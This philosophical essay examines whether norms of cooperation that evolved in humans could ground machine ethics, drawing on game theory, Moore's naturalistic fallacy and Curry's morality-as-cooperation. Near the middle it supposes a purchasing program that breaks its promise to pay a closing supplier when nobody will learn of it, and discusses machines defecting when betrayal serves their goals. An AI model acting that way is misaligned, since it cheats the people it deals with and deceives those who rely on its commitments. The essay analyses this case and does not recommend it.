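# Evolved Cooperation as a Basis for Machine Ethics, and the Objection That Evolved Norms Need Not Be Good

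## How cooperation evolves, and what it would mean to base a machine's values on it

Machine ethics studies which values or norms artificial agents should act on and how they could acquire them. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. Some writers in the field argue that human morality evolved because it made cooperation possible, and that artificial agents could get their values on the same basis or would arrive at them unaided. Cooperation here means behaviour that leaves the participants better off than if each had acted alone, though outsiders may gain or lose by it. Critics reply that a norm's history does not show that it is good, and that a powerful machine may have no reason to follow it.

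Suppose that a norm of keeping promises spread among early humans because groups that had it did better than groups that lacked it. Members of groups with the norm could give food today in exchange for help next month, and members of other groups could not. Would this history give a machine a reason to keep its promises? Before answering, we need to explain how the norm could have spread, because within any group people who break promises seem to do better than those who keep them.

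### The prisoner's dilemma

That person is a free rider, an agent that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing its share. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces the problem to a two-player game called the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tried it in 1950, on two colleagues who played it a hundred times. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess and let the other serve the time.

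Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. The usual payoffs, which Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the better move whatever the other player does. The same is true for the other player, so two players who reason correctly get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, and these need not represent selfish interests. Two agents with any goals, even noble ones, can end up with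 the same poor result if their goals rank the four outcomes in this order.

Repetition changes the calculation. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. It can stand for the probability that there will be a next round, or for a discount on later payoffs; the mathematics is the same. Now suppose the other player follows a strategy that game theorists call GRIM, which is to cooperate until you defect once and then to defect for ever. If you always cooperate, you collect 3 in every round, for a total of 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − *w*). If you defect now, you collect 5 once. After that the other player always defects, your best reply is to defect too, and you collect 1 per round, which adds *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when

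3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying through by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and so *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what a player gains from a single betrayal, and the denominator is the difference between the betrayal payoff and the payoff during the punishment that follows. When *w* is 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and betrayal 14. When *w* is 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and betrayal 5.25, so the threat of punishment no longer deters betrayal. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the player faces the same comparison each round.

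The result is fragile. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation is also vulnerable to mistakes, since one accidental defection between two GRIM players ends it for good. The threat of punishment makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Always defecting is also the best reply to a player who always defects, whatever the value of *w*. More generally, the folk theorem shows that when players care enough about the future, the repeated game has stable outcomes with any share of cooperation from none to all.

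### Stability is not merit

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common in a population. The first concept suits agents who choose their strategies, while the second suits populations in which successful strategies spread through offspring or imitation.

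The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the exact condition for evolutionary stability, which the biologist John Maynard Smith proposed. In it, E(*a*, *b*) is the payoff to strategy *a* when it meets strategy *b*. A strategy *s* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *m*, either E(*s*, *s*) is greater than E(*m*, *s*), or the two are equal and E(*s*, *m*) is greater than E(*m*, *m*). In the first case, newcomers playing *m* do worse against the natives than the natives do against one another. In the second, they do equally well against the natives, but the natives do better against newcomers than newcomers do against one another. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium with itself, but not every such equilibrium is evolutionarily stable.

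Neither definition requires the outcome to be good for anyone. In the single-round dilemma, defection passes Maynard Smith's test because a defector among defectors gets 1, while a lone cooperator among them gets 0. Cooperation fails the test because a lone defector among cooperators gets 5, while they get 3. In the stable state everyone gets 1, although everyone would get 3 if they all cooperated.

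A second case concerns fairness. Two people must divide a cake of ten slices. Each names a number of slices; if the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated populations that play this game repeatedly, with the more successful demands spreading, and found that "ask for five" took over from roughly 62 per cent of starting points. In one simulation, however, the population settled at about two-thirds asking for four slices and one-third asking for six. This mixture lasts because both demands do equally well. Those who ask for four always get four, while those who ask for six get six from the first group and nothing from each other, which also averages four. A newcomer who asks for five gets it only two times in three, an average of 3.3, and dies out. The population therefore keeps a rule that is both unequal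 and wasteful, since under equal division everyone would get five. When players tended to meet others of their own type, even slightly, equal division became almost certain. Which rule evolves thus depends on where the population starts and who meets whom, and neither has any bearing on whether the rule is fair.

Even good outcomes that are called stable in the repeated game can break down. Among GRIM players, an agent that cooperates unconditionally behaves just as they do and earns as much, so unconditional cooperators can accumulate by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can thrive by exploiting them. For any strategy in the repeated dilemma, some newcomer can match it in this way, so no strategy meets Maynard Smith's condition if every strategy is allowed as a newcomer.

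### How cooperation spreads

In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (2006) defines a cooperator as an individual that bears a cost *c* so that another can receive a larger benefit *b*, both measured in reproductive success, or fitness. A defector does not help others and bears no cost. If individuals meet at random, defectors always do better than cooperators in the same population, so cooperators gradually die out and the population's average fitness falls. Cooperation therefore needs some mechanism that directs its benefits towards other cooperators. Nowak describes five such mechanisms. Four matter most for the debate about morality; in the fifth, cooperators survive by clustering together in a network of neighbours.

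Kinship is the oldest explanation of cooperation. A gene that disposes its bearer to help relatives can spread because the relatives may carry copies of it. Under William Hamilton's rule, it spreads when *r* > *c*/*b*, where *c* is the fitness the helper loses, *b* is the fitness the relative gains, and *r* is relatedness, the probability that the two share a gene by descent. Relatedness is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins, so a helper who loses one unit of fitness must bring a brother more than two units, or a cousin more than eight. *Evolution of Cooperation* (2013) gives the example of sterile worker ants, which leave no offspring but pass on shared genes by helping their relative, the queen. Kinship cannot fully explain human cooperation. Most studies of who helps whom find that it matters, but *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* points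 to ample evidence that people also cooperate well beyond their families.

Reciprocity covers unrelated individuals who meet repeatedly, where one helps now because the other may help later. Nowak's condition is *w* > *c*/*b*, where *w* is the probability of another encounter. This is the threshold from the repeated dilemma in different notation. A one-time betrayal saves the cost *c*, and the difference in payoff between betrayal and mutual defection is *b*, so the fraction that came to 0.5 above becomes *c*/*b*. Populations can do better than GRIM's unending punishment. When players sometimes make mistakes, selection can favour strategies that occasionally forgive a defection, because a single mistake traps strict retaliators in long runs of defection.

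People often help others they will never meet again. Reputation can sustain this if others see the act and talk about it, and if people prefer to help those with a good reputation. Cooperation can evolve this way only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other person's reputation. This mechanism depends heavily on memory and language, and Nowak connects it with the evolution of morality and social norms. It also needs a rule for deciding who has a good reputation. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes a model in which selection produced a simple rule under which people earn a good reputation by helping good individuals or refusing to help bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Giving people a bad reputation for helping someone who already has one may sustain cooperation, but it is not obviously morally right.

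The mechanism in the story about promises is competition between groups. In Nowak's model, individuals help only members of their own group. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within a mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split in two more often than groups of defectors. Each time a group splits, another disappears. When selection is weak and splitting is rare, cooperation can evolve if *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum group size and *m* is the number of groups. With forty groups of up to twenty members, the benefit must be more than one and a half times the cost. With only five such groups, it must be more than five times the cost. Biologists have argued for decades about how much group selection explains. In this model, the promise-keepers "did better" in the sense that their groups multiplied and replaced others. Nothing in the model requires them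 to keep promises to an outsider, meaning anyone a cooperating group affects who is not a party to its arrangement.

### Three questions about one norm

Even if group competition explains why people keep promises, it doesn't settle whether they ought to keep them, or to whom. Why humans have the norms they have is a causal question, and the evidence for it comes from biology, anthropology and history. Whether people ought to keep promises is a question about which norms are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* traces a good deal of confusion to the word "morality", which scientists use for a set of observed judgments, feelings and habits, and philosophers use for whatever norms people ought to adopt. The two uses are separated by the is–ought gap, Hume's point that a conclusion about what ought to be done does not follow from premises that state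 only facts. For example, someone can accept an evolutionary explanation of the tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders and still think that the tendency should be resisted.

Which norms a machine will follow is a third question, separate from why those norms evolved and whether they are right. Engineers might know exactly why promise-keeping evolved, and moral philosophers might agree that it is right, but a particular machine might still break its promises whenever that served its goals. Whether it does depends on what it is trying to achieve, whether it will meet the same partners again, whether they can find out how it behaved, and whether they can do anything about it.

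### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A trader who delivers the goods because she wants the customer to come back treats promise-keeping as instrumental. One who would deliver even to a customer about to leave the country permanently treats it as final. The two behave alike while *w* is high, but when it drops below the threshold, the first trader no longer has a reason to deliver. In a related way, biologists distinguish biological altruism, which is defined by effects on reproduction, from psychological altruism, which means caring about others for their own sake. The conditions on *r*, *w* and *q* concern effects, so an agent could meet them without caring about anyone.

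Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a highly intelligent machine could lack moral final goals altogether. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine could use to calculate the digits of pi as well as to pursue justice. Bostrom suggests that an alien from a social species might well show loyalty to its group, resentment of free riders and perhaps concern for its reputation, because evolution produces creatures like that, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

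The word "almost" allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. A more serious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and be moved to act on them. Bostrom replies that, on Hume's theory of motivation, beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Even if that theory is false, he argues, other desires might override the moral belief, or an agent might plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp moral facts. The thesis is also easier to defend because it defines intelligence narrowly. A philosopher who thinks that a fully rational agent must respond to moral reasons can accept the thesis and conclude only that a brilliant planner may not be fully rational.

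The thesis is also a claim about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build, so designers might still succeed in making a machine that values keeping its word. Bostrom describes a case in which an agent would have reason to give itself this value. If potential partners will not deal with it because they expect it to cheat, it could make honouring its commitments a final goal and let them verify that it has done so. The pressure that may have favoured promise-keeping in humans would then act on a machine as well, provided that the machine stands to gain from the deals and its partners can inspect its goals.

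## Spencer's evolutionary ethics and Moore's naturalistic fallacy

Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) was an English philosopher who tried to derive a moral standard from evolution. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that moral rules were losing the authority they had held as commands of God, and that a society that lost its old rules before finding better ones would be in danger. He thought science could supply the replacements.

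### More evolved conduct as better conduct

Spencer began with conduct in general, which he defined as the adjustment of acts to ends. The movements of an epileptic fit have no purpose, so they are not conduct. Animals adjust their acts to ends with varying success. Microscopic creatures that swim at random meet food or predators by chance, and ninety-nine in a hundred starve or get eaten within a few hours. Conduct is more evolved, in Spencer's sense, when it does better at keeping the agent alive, raising its offspring, and letting its fellows do the same.

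That last requirement brings in cooperation. A hawk that kills small birds to feed its brood serves its own ends well, but Spencer considered its conduct imperfectly evolved, because there would be more life in total if creatures could reach their ends without preventing others from reaching theirs. He concluded that conduct can reach the limit of its evolution only in a permanently peaceful society, where people pursue their ends without hindering each other, and that it rises higher still if they also help one another. Some present-day writers on machine ethics have much the same ideal, a world in which every agent can pursue its own goals.

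Spencer connected "more evolved" with "good" by looking at how people use the word "good". People call a knife good when it cuts well and an umbrella bad when it lets the rain in. He argued that they judge conduct in the same way, by how well it achieves its ends, and reserve their strongest praise for conduct that helps others to live fully. Since evolution also improves the adjustment of acts to ends, he concluded that the conduct we call good is the relatively more evolved conduct.

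Spencer saw that this assumes life is worth living, since someone who thinks life is a misfortune will condemn whatever prolongs it. But he claimed that optimists and pessimists agree that life is good if it brings more pleasure than pain. With this premise added, his argument runs as follows.

1. More evolved conduct produces more life, for the agent, its offspring and its fellows.
2. Life brings more pleasure than pain.
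3. Conduct is good or bad according to whether its total effects are pleasant or painful.
4. Therefore more evolved conduct is better conduct.

Premise 1 is about evolution, and premise 2 is a factual claim about how lives go. Premise 3 is a moral claim, which no study of hawks could establish.

### Huxley's reply

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked the "ethics of evolution" in an 1893 lecture. The lecture and a long introduction he published in 1894 make up his *Evolution and Ethics*. Huxley agreed that the moral sentiments had probably evolved, but he pointed out that the immoral sentiments had evolved too, and that a thief follows nature just as much as a philanthropist does. If having evolved counted in favour of a sentiment, it would count equally in favour of moral and immoral ones.

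Huxley also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" had misled people, because "fittest" suggests "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

Huxley's most famous claim was that moral progress depends on combating natural selection rather than imitating it, because natural selection rewards self-assertion and morality requires self-restraint. He compared society to a garden, which survives only because a gardener keeps working against the conditions outside it.

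This opposition is hard to reconcile with Huxley's own account of how societies began. In the introduction he wrote that cooperation gave early societies a great advantage, and that the tribes with the most order and the most loyal mutual support would have outlasted the rest. John Dewey argued in an 1898 article, also called *Evolution and Ethics*, that even in the lecture some of Huxley's wording showed he did not think the opposition was complete. A more careful version of Huxley's view would be that competition within a group and competition between groups reward different conduct, as they do in Nowak's model, and that neither reliably rewards what is right.

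Huxley also raised the opposite problem, that an admirable norm can be unable to survive unaided. The golden rule tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. Anyone in a robber's place would want to escape punishment, so the rule, applied strictly, forbids enforcing the law. Huxley wrote that people can follow it "only under the protection of a society which repudiates it". Similarly, unconditional cooperators in the repeated prisoner's dilemma do well only while others keep defectors in check.

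### What Moore said about Spencer

Ten years after Huxley's lecture, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore published *Principia Ethica*, which made the term "naturalistic fallacy" famous. In its second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore (1903) examined a passage in which Spencer says that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative, and presents this as an implication of the theory of evolution. Moore replied that Spencer had tried to prove only that such conduct is more evolved, and had left out the essential step of showing that what is more evolved is better.

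Moore was less sure than his reputation suggests that Spencer had committed the fallacy. He thought Spencer's language was too loose to show that Spencer used "better" to mean only "more evolved", and he named the French philosopher Guyau as a clearer example. He also recognised that Spencer's main view was that pleasure is the only good and that the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Spencer, Weinstein (2024) says that Moore was wrong to conclude that Spencer committed the fallacy. Moore's own chapter partly supports Weinstein, although Moore still suspected that Spencer had confused "good" with "pleasant".

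Moore also had a criticism of the pleasure-based view that does not depend on accusing Spencer of a fallacy. Spencer thought it enough to show that more evolved conduct produces more life and that life contains more pleasure than pain. But suppose one way of living supports a thousand people with one unit of surplus pleasure each, and another supports a hundred people with twenty units each. The first produces ten times as much life but half as much pleasure. If pleasure is the only good, the second is better, even though it is less evolved by Spencer's standard. Spencer must either give up the link between evolution and goodness in such cases or admit that he values quantity of life for its own sake.

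### Three objections under one name

Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, found eight mistakes that writers have called the naturalistic fallacy. They include defining values in terms of facts, assuming that whatever exists ought to exist, and offering an explanation when asked for a justification. The three objections that matter most for evolved norms rest on different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

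Hume's objection concerns the form of an argument:

1. A conclusion about what someone ought to do does not follow from premises that state only facts.
2. "Norm N spread because it sustained cooperation" states only a fact.
3. Therefore it does not follow from this alone that anyone ought to follow N.

Hume was criticizing moralists who claimed to derive duties by reason alone. He listed seven relations that reason can find between ideas, including resemblance, contrariety and causation, and argued that these moralists had not shown how any of them leads from "is" to "ought". He thought that desires, which he called passions, make the connection. In Curry's example, if you want to get to Grand Central Station, and the Number 4 train goes there, you ought to take the Number 4. Without that desire, it doesn't follow from the train's destination that you ought to take it.

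More recently, the biologist E. O. Wilson argued that because human genes came from a common pool and will return to one, we ought not to endanger the pool. The philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that this requires a further premise, that we ought not to endanger the long-term survival of our genes. The argument works with that premise, but Wilson had neither stated nor defended it. Hume's objection thus shows that an argument is incomplete, not that its conclusion is false.

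Moore's open question argument concerns the meaning of "good". Applied to Spencer, it runs:

1. If "good" meant "more evolved", then asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be the same as asking whether more evolved conduct is more evolved.
2. These are different questions, because someone who understands both expressions can seriously doubt that more evolved conduct is good.
3. Therefore "good" does not mean "more evolved".

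In his first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore tried the argument on a more sophisticated definition, that the good is what we desire to desire. We can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, and this is plainly a different question from whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore thought every definition would fail in the same way, and inferred that "good" names a simple, indefinable property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, the argument applies equally well to "right" and "ought", and Henry Sidgwick had already used a form of it against Spencer in passing.

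The third objection, which I will call nothing more elaborate than the selection objection, concerns what natural selection actually does:

1. Selection spreads whatever survives and reproduces best in the conditions that happen to hold.
2. What survives and reproduces best in those conditions may be bad.
3. Therefore the fact that a norm spread does not show that it is good.

Huxley's lichens illustrate premise 1, and Moore made the same point. He wrote that survival of the fittest means only "the survival of the fittest to survive", and that if the climate changed, a species we think far lower could replace us. He mentioned the belief of his time that "higher races" tended to outlast others such as the North American Indians, and remarked, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." An advantage in killing explains why a group survives, but it does not make the group better. Norms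 can also prevail without being good. In Skyrms's simulations, one population settled on a division of the cake that was unequal and wasteful.

Unlike the other two objections, this one depends on empirical facts. If selection favoured only good norms, premise 2 would be false and the spread of a norm would be excellent evidence of its merit. Hume's point about logic and Moore's point about meaning would still hold.

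### Which replies meet which objections

The American philosopher William Frankena answered Moore in a 1939 paper. In the passage Curry quotes, he argues that a critic cannot use the charge of committing the naturalistic fallacy to settle a discussion, because the charge could only be the discussion's conclusion. Suppose a philosopher says that goodness is simply the tendency to promote cooperation. She denies that these are two properties, so a critic who begins by accusing her of confusing them has assumed what he needs to prove, which is that they are distinct.

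Moore could answer that the open question argument is his proof. But a version of Frankena's complaint applies to its second premise. People can know how to use a word and still fail to recognise a correct definition of it. For a child who can pick out circles, it may feel like an open question whether every circle is a set of points at the same distance from a centre, although the definition is correct. In the same way, a question about goodness might feel open only because the right analysis is not obvious. This reply weakens Moore's argument but does not affect the selection objection, which is not about the meaning of "good".

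Another reply accepts that "good" differs in meaning from any natural term but holds that the two could still name the same property. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning too. People used the word "water" for centuries without knowing any chemistry, and they could sensibly have asked whether water was H2O. Chemists found by investigation that it is. "Good" might likewise name a natural property that reflection on the word would not reveal. If so, Moore's argument shows that we have two concepts but leaves open whether there are two properties.

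Critics of this analogy respond with a thought experiment. Imagine two populations that both use "good" to praise conduct and to decide what to do. One uses it for equal division, and the other for a custom that gives some people six slices of cake and others four. If "good" worked like "water", the two populations would be talking about different things, like people who use the same word for two different liquids. But they seem to disagree about how to share a cake. The analogy may still hold, since its defenders can say that both populations are trying to refer to the same property and one of them is mistaken. They then have to explain what determines which property that is, and the history of either population's custom will not be enough.

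The water reply affects how Hume's objection applies. If goodness were the property of sustaining cooperation, then "N sustains cooperation" would establish that N is good, even if "good" and "sustains cooperation" differ in meaning. Hume's rule about valid arguments would still hold, because the identity would serve as the extra premise. A philosopher who relies on this identity must defend it, just as Wilson needed to defend his premise about genes.

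Curry offers the most ambitious reply, defending a complete evolutionary naturalism against all eight versions of the fallacy. In his theory, values are the goals of evolved desires, and moral values are the goals of the desires that evolved for cooperation. He accepts Hume's rule, but holds that evolved desires supply the end that reasoning about means needs. For example, if you want to punish cheats, and Derek cheated, you ought to punish Derek. This reconciles evolutionary ethics with Hume's objection, but only for agents that have the desire.

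Curry's treatment of Moore is less convincing. He argues that Moore's argument cannot count against a theory like Hume's, because both philosophers held that goodness is in the mind and not in the world. But in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* Moore describes good as a "unique property of things", which is hard to reconcile with the view that it exists only in the mind. Curry's position would be easier to defend with Frankena's reply or the water analogy.

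Curry accepts the selection objection. He agrees that being natural, having evolved or merely existing does not make a norm good. His 2004 thesis, *Morality as Natural History*, rejects the claim that natural goals are good, and distinguishes it from the claim that good goals happen to be natural. Curry counts desires as moral if they promote the common good. This test rules out many evolved desires, including any desire to exploit other people.

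This raises the question of what justifies the test. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard says that people who study ethics want to know what they really ought to do, not just why they think they ought to do it. Curry answers that justification has to stop somewhere. A religious believer stops at God's commands, and a follower of Hume at certain desires. He compares morality with taste. If humans find sugar sweet because their ancestors needed energy, it makes no sense to ask whether sugar is *really* sweet, apart from how it tastes to anyone. Someone who believes in an independent standard of goodness may be right, but has to argue for it.

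If Curry is right about humans, the comparison with taste has an awkward consequence for machines. An animal that cannot taste sugar is not mistaken about sugar. By the same reasoning, a machine that lacks the human moral desires is not mistaken if it cares nothing for the common good. Humans could still sincerely call its conduct bad, but Curry's account would give the machine no reason to change.

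### If Moore's argument about meaning fails

Even if Moore was wrong and goodness is a natural property, the fact that a norm spread would not by itself show that the norm is good. The inference would still depend on which natural property goodness is.

A norm can spread without being good, whether goodness is the tendency to promote the common good, pleasure, or even the tendency to sustain cooperation. The unequal division of the cake spread without promoting the common good. A norm that makes its followers miserable can spread if it also makes them more fertile. And selection often favours defection over cooperation, as in the single-round prisoner's dilemma.

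Only identifying goodness with whatever selection favours would block the selection objection completely. Defection would then be good in any population where it wins, and so would massacre, if the attackers left more descendants. Hardly anyone would accept this. Calling those outcomes "good" would not make them more worth choosing, and people would need a new word for what they had been asking about. Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that moral beliefs lose their justification because selection shaped them without regard to truth. These arguments can also do without a definition of "good" or a step from "is" to "ought", as Nuccetelli observes in *Moral Knowledge*.

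Moore allowed three uses of evolution in ethics that involve no fallacy. Someone may claim that evolution has on the whole been progress, or that being more evolved usually goes together with being better, provided they defend an independent account of what is better and then check it against the results. The third use is evolutionary theory's role in helping people find out what they can achieve and how. Moore called this role "humble", but it is the most useful of the three for machine ethics. A designer can use the conditions on repeated encounters and reputation to judge when a norm of cooperation is likely to last, once someone has decided that it is worth having.

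### From an evolved norm to a machine's duty

The argument that would take evolved cooperation as a basis for machine ethics can now be written down in its shortest form:

1. Norm N spread among humans because it sustained cooperation.
2. Therefore a machine ought to follow N.

A conclusion about what a machine should do now does not follow from a premise about the human past alone. The argument needs a bridging premise, an evaluative or practical claim that connects the two. The three main candidates lead to different kinds of "ought".

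**Cooperation is itself good.** If agents ought to support what is good, and N still sustains cooperation, then a machine ought to follow N whatever its goals. This premise is weak because cooperation requires only that the participants benefit. Companies that fix prices cooperate, and so do the members of a raiding party. Their norms of loyalty may be excellent at sustaining cooperation that harms customers or neighbours. The premise becomes more plausible if it covers only cooperation that is fair to everyone affected. But then fairness determines which norms are acceptable, and N's evolutionary history is at most a clue to its effects. A norm that sustained fair cooperation in small bands of hunters might not do so among millions of copies of a program.

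**Following N serves the machine's own goals.** This has the same form as the advice about the train, and it satisfies Hume's rule without any moral premise. A machine that expects to meet its partners again may well do best by keeping its promises. But if it gives later rounds too little weight, betrayal serves its goals better, and the same premise then supports betrayal. The resulting "ought" is prudential and holds only as long as the conditions that support it. The premise depends on whether N serves this machine's goals among these partners, not on why N spread among humans.

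**Humans want machines to follow N.** People rely on norms such as promise-keeping in dealing with one another, and they can more easily predict and trust a machine that follows those norms. If designers ought to build what people want, they ought to build machines that follow N. This duty falls on the designers. The machine itself has a reason to follow N only if it cares what humans want, or if its makers have succeeded in giving it N as a goal. The argument also leaves open whose wishes count. People sometimes want a machine to favour them over outsiders, and they may want machines to follow better norms than the ones humans happened to evolve.

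Suppose a purchasing program has promised to pay a supplier after delivery. The goods have arrived, but the supplier is about to close permanently, and nobody else will learn whether it was paid. If fair cooperation is good, the program ought to pay, because the supplier kept its side of the bargain. If the program's only goal is to save its owner money, following the norm no longer serves that goal, and the prudential argument favors keeping the money. If the standard is what humans want, the supplier wants payment but the owner may not, so someone has to decide whose wishes the designers should have built in.

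## Curry's theory of morality as cooperation

In *Morality as Cooperation* (2016), Curry argues that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in human social life. Earlier evolutionary accounts relied mostly on kinship and reciprocity. Curry starts from game theory, which distinguishes many situations where people can gain by cooperating, and he predicts a separate moral value for each. He calls the list a "Periodic Table of Ethics", and it can grow if game theorists describe further problems. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tests a version with seven entries.

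| Problem | Behaviour that solves it | Moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, so helping them can pay | Caring for children, helping relatives | Family values |
| People gain by acting together but do not know what the others will do | Forming alliances, following local customs, favouring one's group | Group loyalty |
| Free riders can take a benefit and give nothing back | Returning favours, taking revenge, making amends | Reciprocity |
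| Rivals would both suffer in a fight | Displaying strength and courage | Bravery |
| Rivals would both suffer in a fight, and one is weaker | Deferring to the stronger | Respect for superiors |
| Several people want something that they can divide | Splitting it, compromising, taking turns | Fairness |
| Several people want something that one of them already holds | Leaving it with the holder | Property rights |

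### From a game to a norm

The property norm comes from a game called Hawk–Dove. Two animals want the same prize, which is worth 4 to either. A Hawk fights for it, and a Dove shares with another Dove but retreats from a Hawk. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, so each gets −3 on average.

| | The other plays Hawk | The other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
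| **You play Dove** | 0 | 2 |

Neither strategy can take over completely, because a lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks get −3, and a lone Hawk among Doves gets 4 while the Doves get 2. The population settles at 40 per cent Hawks, where Hawks and Doves both average 1.2.

Another strategy is to play Hawk when already holding the prize and Dove when arriving second. If everyone follows this rule and is the holder half the time, each player gets 4 as holder and 0 as newcomer, an average of 2. Among these players, someone who always fights also gets 4 as holder but −3 as newcomer, an average of 0.5, and someone who never fights gets 2 as holder and 0 as newcomer, an average of 1. The rule therefore passes Maynard Smith's test for evolutionary stability, and it leaves everyone better off than in the mixed population of Hawks and Doves.

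The opposite rule, that the holder always gives way to the newcomer, passes the same test with the same numbers. The arithmetic therefore explains why some rule about possession would spread, but not why people favour the holder. They probably do so because, under the opposite rule, each new owner would soon lose the prize to the next arrival, so nobody would gain much by taking it or looking after it.

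The theory bases group loyalty on a different game, in which nobody is tempted to cheat. Two hunters can each go to the east valley or the west valley. Each gets 3 if they go to the same one and nothing if they don't. If they choose at random, they meet half the time and average 1.5 each. A custom of hunting in the east, or a leader who picks the valley, raises this to 3. This explains why people might value following local customs and sticking with their companions. It doesn't by itself explain why they would favour their own group over strangers, because the hunters only need to know where to meet. Such favouritism makes more sense in alliances whose members gain by standing together against somebody else.

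Neither game explains why people regard such rules as moral. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any idea of duty. He asked why people don't simply like cooperation the way they like ice cream. Curry and colleagues replied that someone acting alone can go by personal preference, but people who need others to cooperate must appeal to a standard that everyone can share.

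### The evidence from ethnography

The theory predicts that people in every culture will consider the seven kinds of behaviour morally good. To test this, Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies). They took a standard random sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. They gathered 3,460 paragraphs that indexers had filed under ethics or norms, or that matched searches for keywords and headings such as "Mutual Aid".

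Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codes was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.75 for property. It was only 0.14 for fairness because the third coder had counted general praise of sharing as well as the division of disputed goods. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed.

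Of their 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

Curry and colleagues found positive evidence for property in 54 of the 60 societies, for family in 47, for group loyalty in 44, for reciprocity in 43, for respect in 35 and for bravery in 32. They found it for fairness in only 9, so the claim that fairness is universal rests on a small part of the sample. They think the archive understates how common these values are. They found more of the seven values in societies on which the archive held more paragraphs. Their definition of fairness was also narrower than their definition of helping family.

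Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to search the texts for words associated with each value. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people made a living. Their results matched the earlier hand-coding well enough to validate the method. But the texts came from the same archive, so the larger study is not an independent check on what ethnographers chose to write down. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation in 15 cultures, warns that research based on coded ethnographies suffers from systematic gaps in the data, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories.

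More recent work has used the theory more than tested it. *Less Is Moral* (2026), a paper on methods for detecting moral values in people's endorsements, compares Curry's theory with moral foundations theory, a rival that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The paper treats the two theories as largely complementary, although Curry and colleagues predict that care and purity are not separate moral domains.

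### Could the coding have found condemned cooperation?

Coders could mark a behaviour as bad, so in principle a paragraph reporting that a people condemned obeying chiefs or helping relatives would have counted against the theory. Such cases were almost completely absent, which is good evidence against John Locke's claim, quoted by Curry and colleagues, that almost every moral principle is condemned somewhere.

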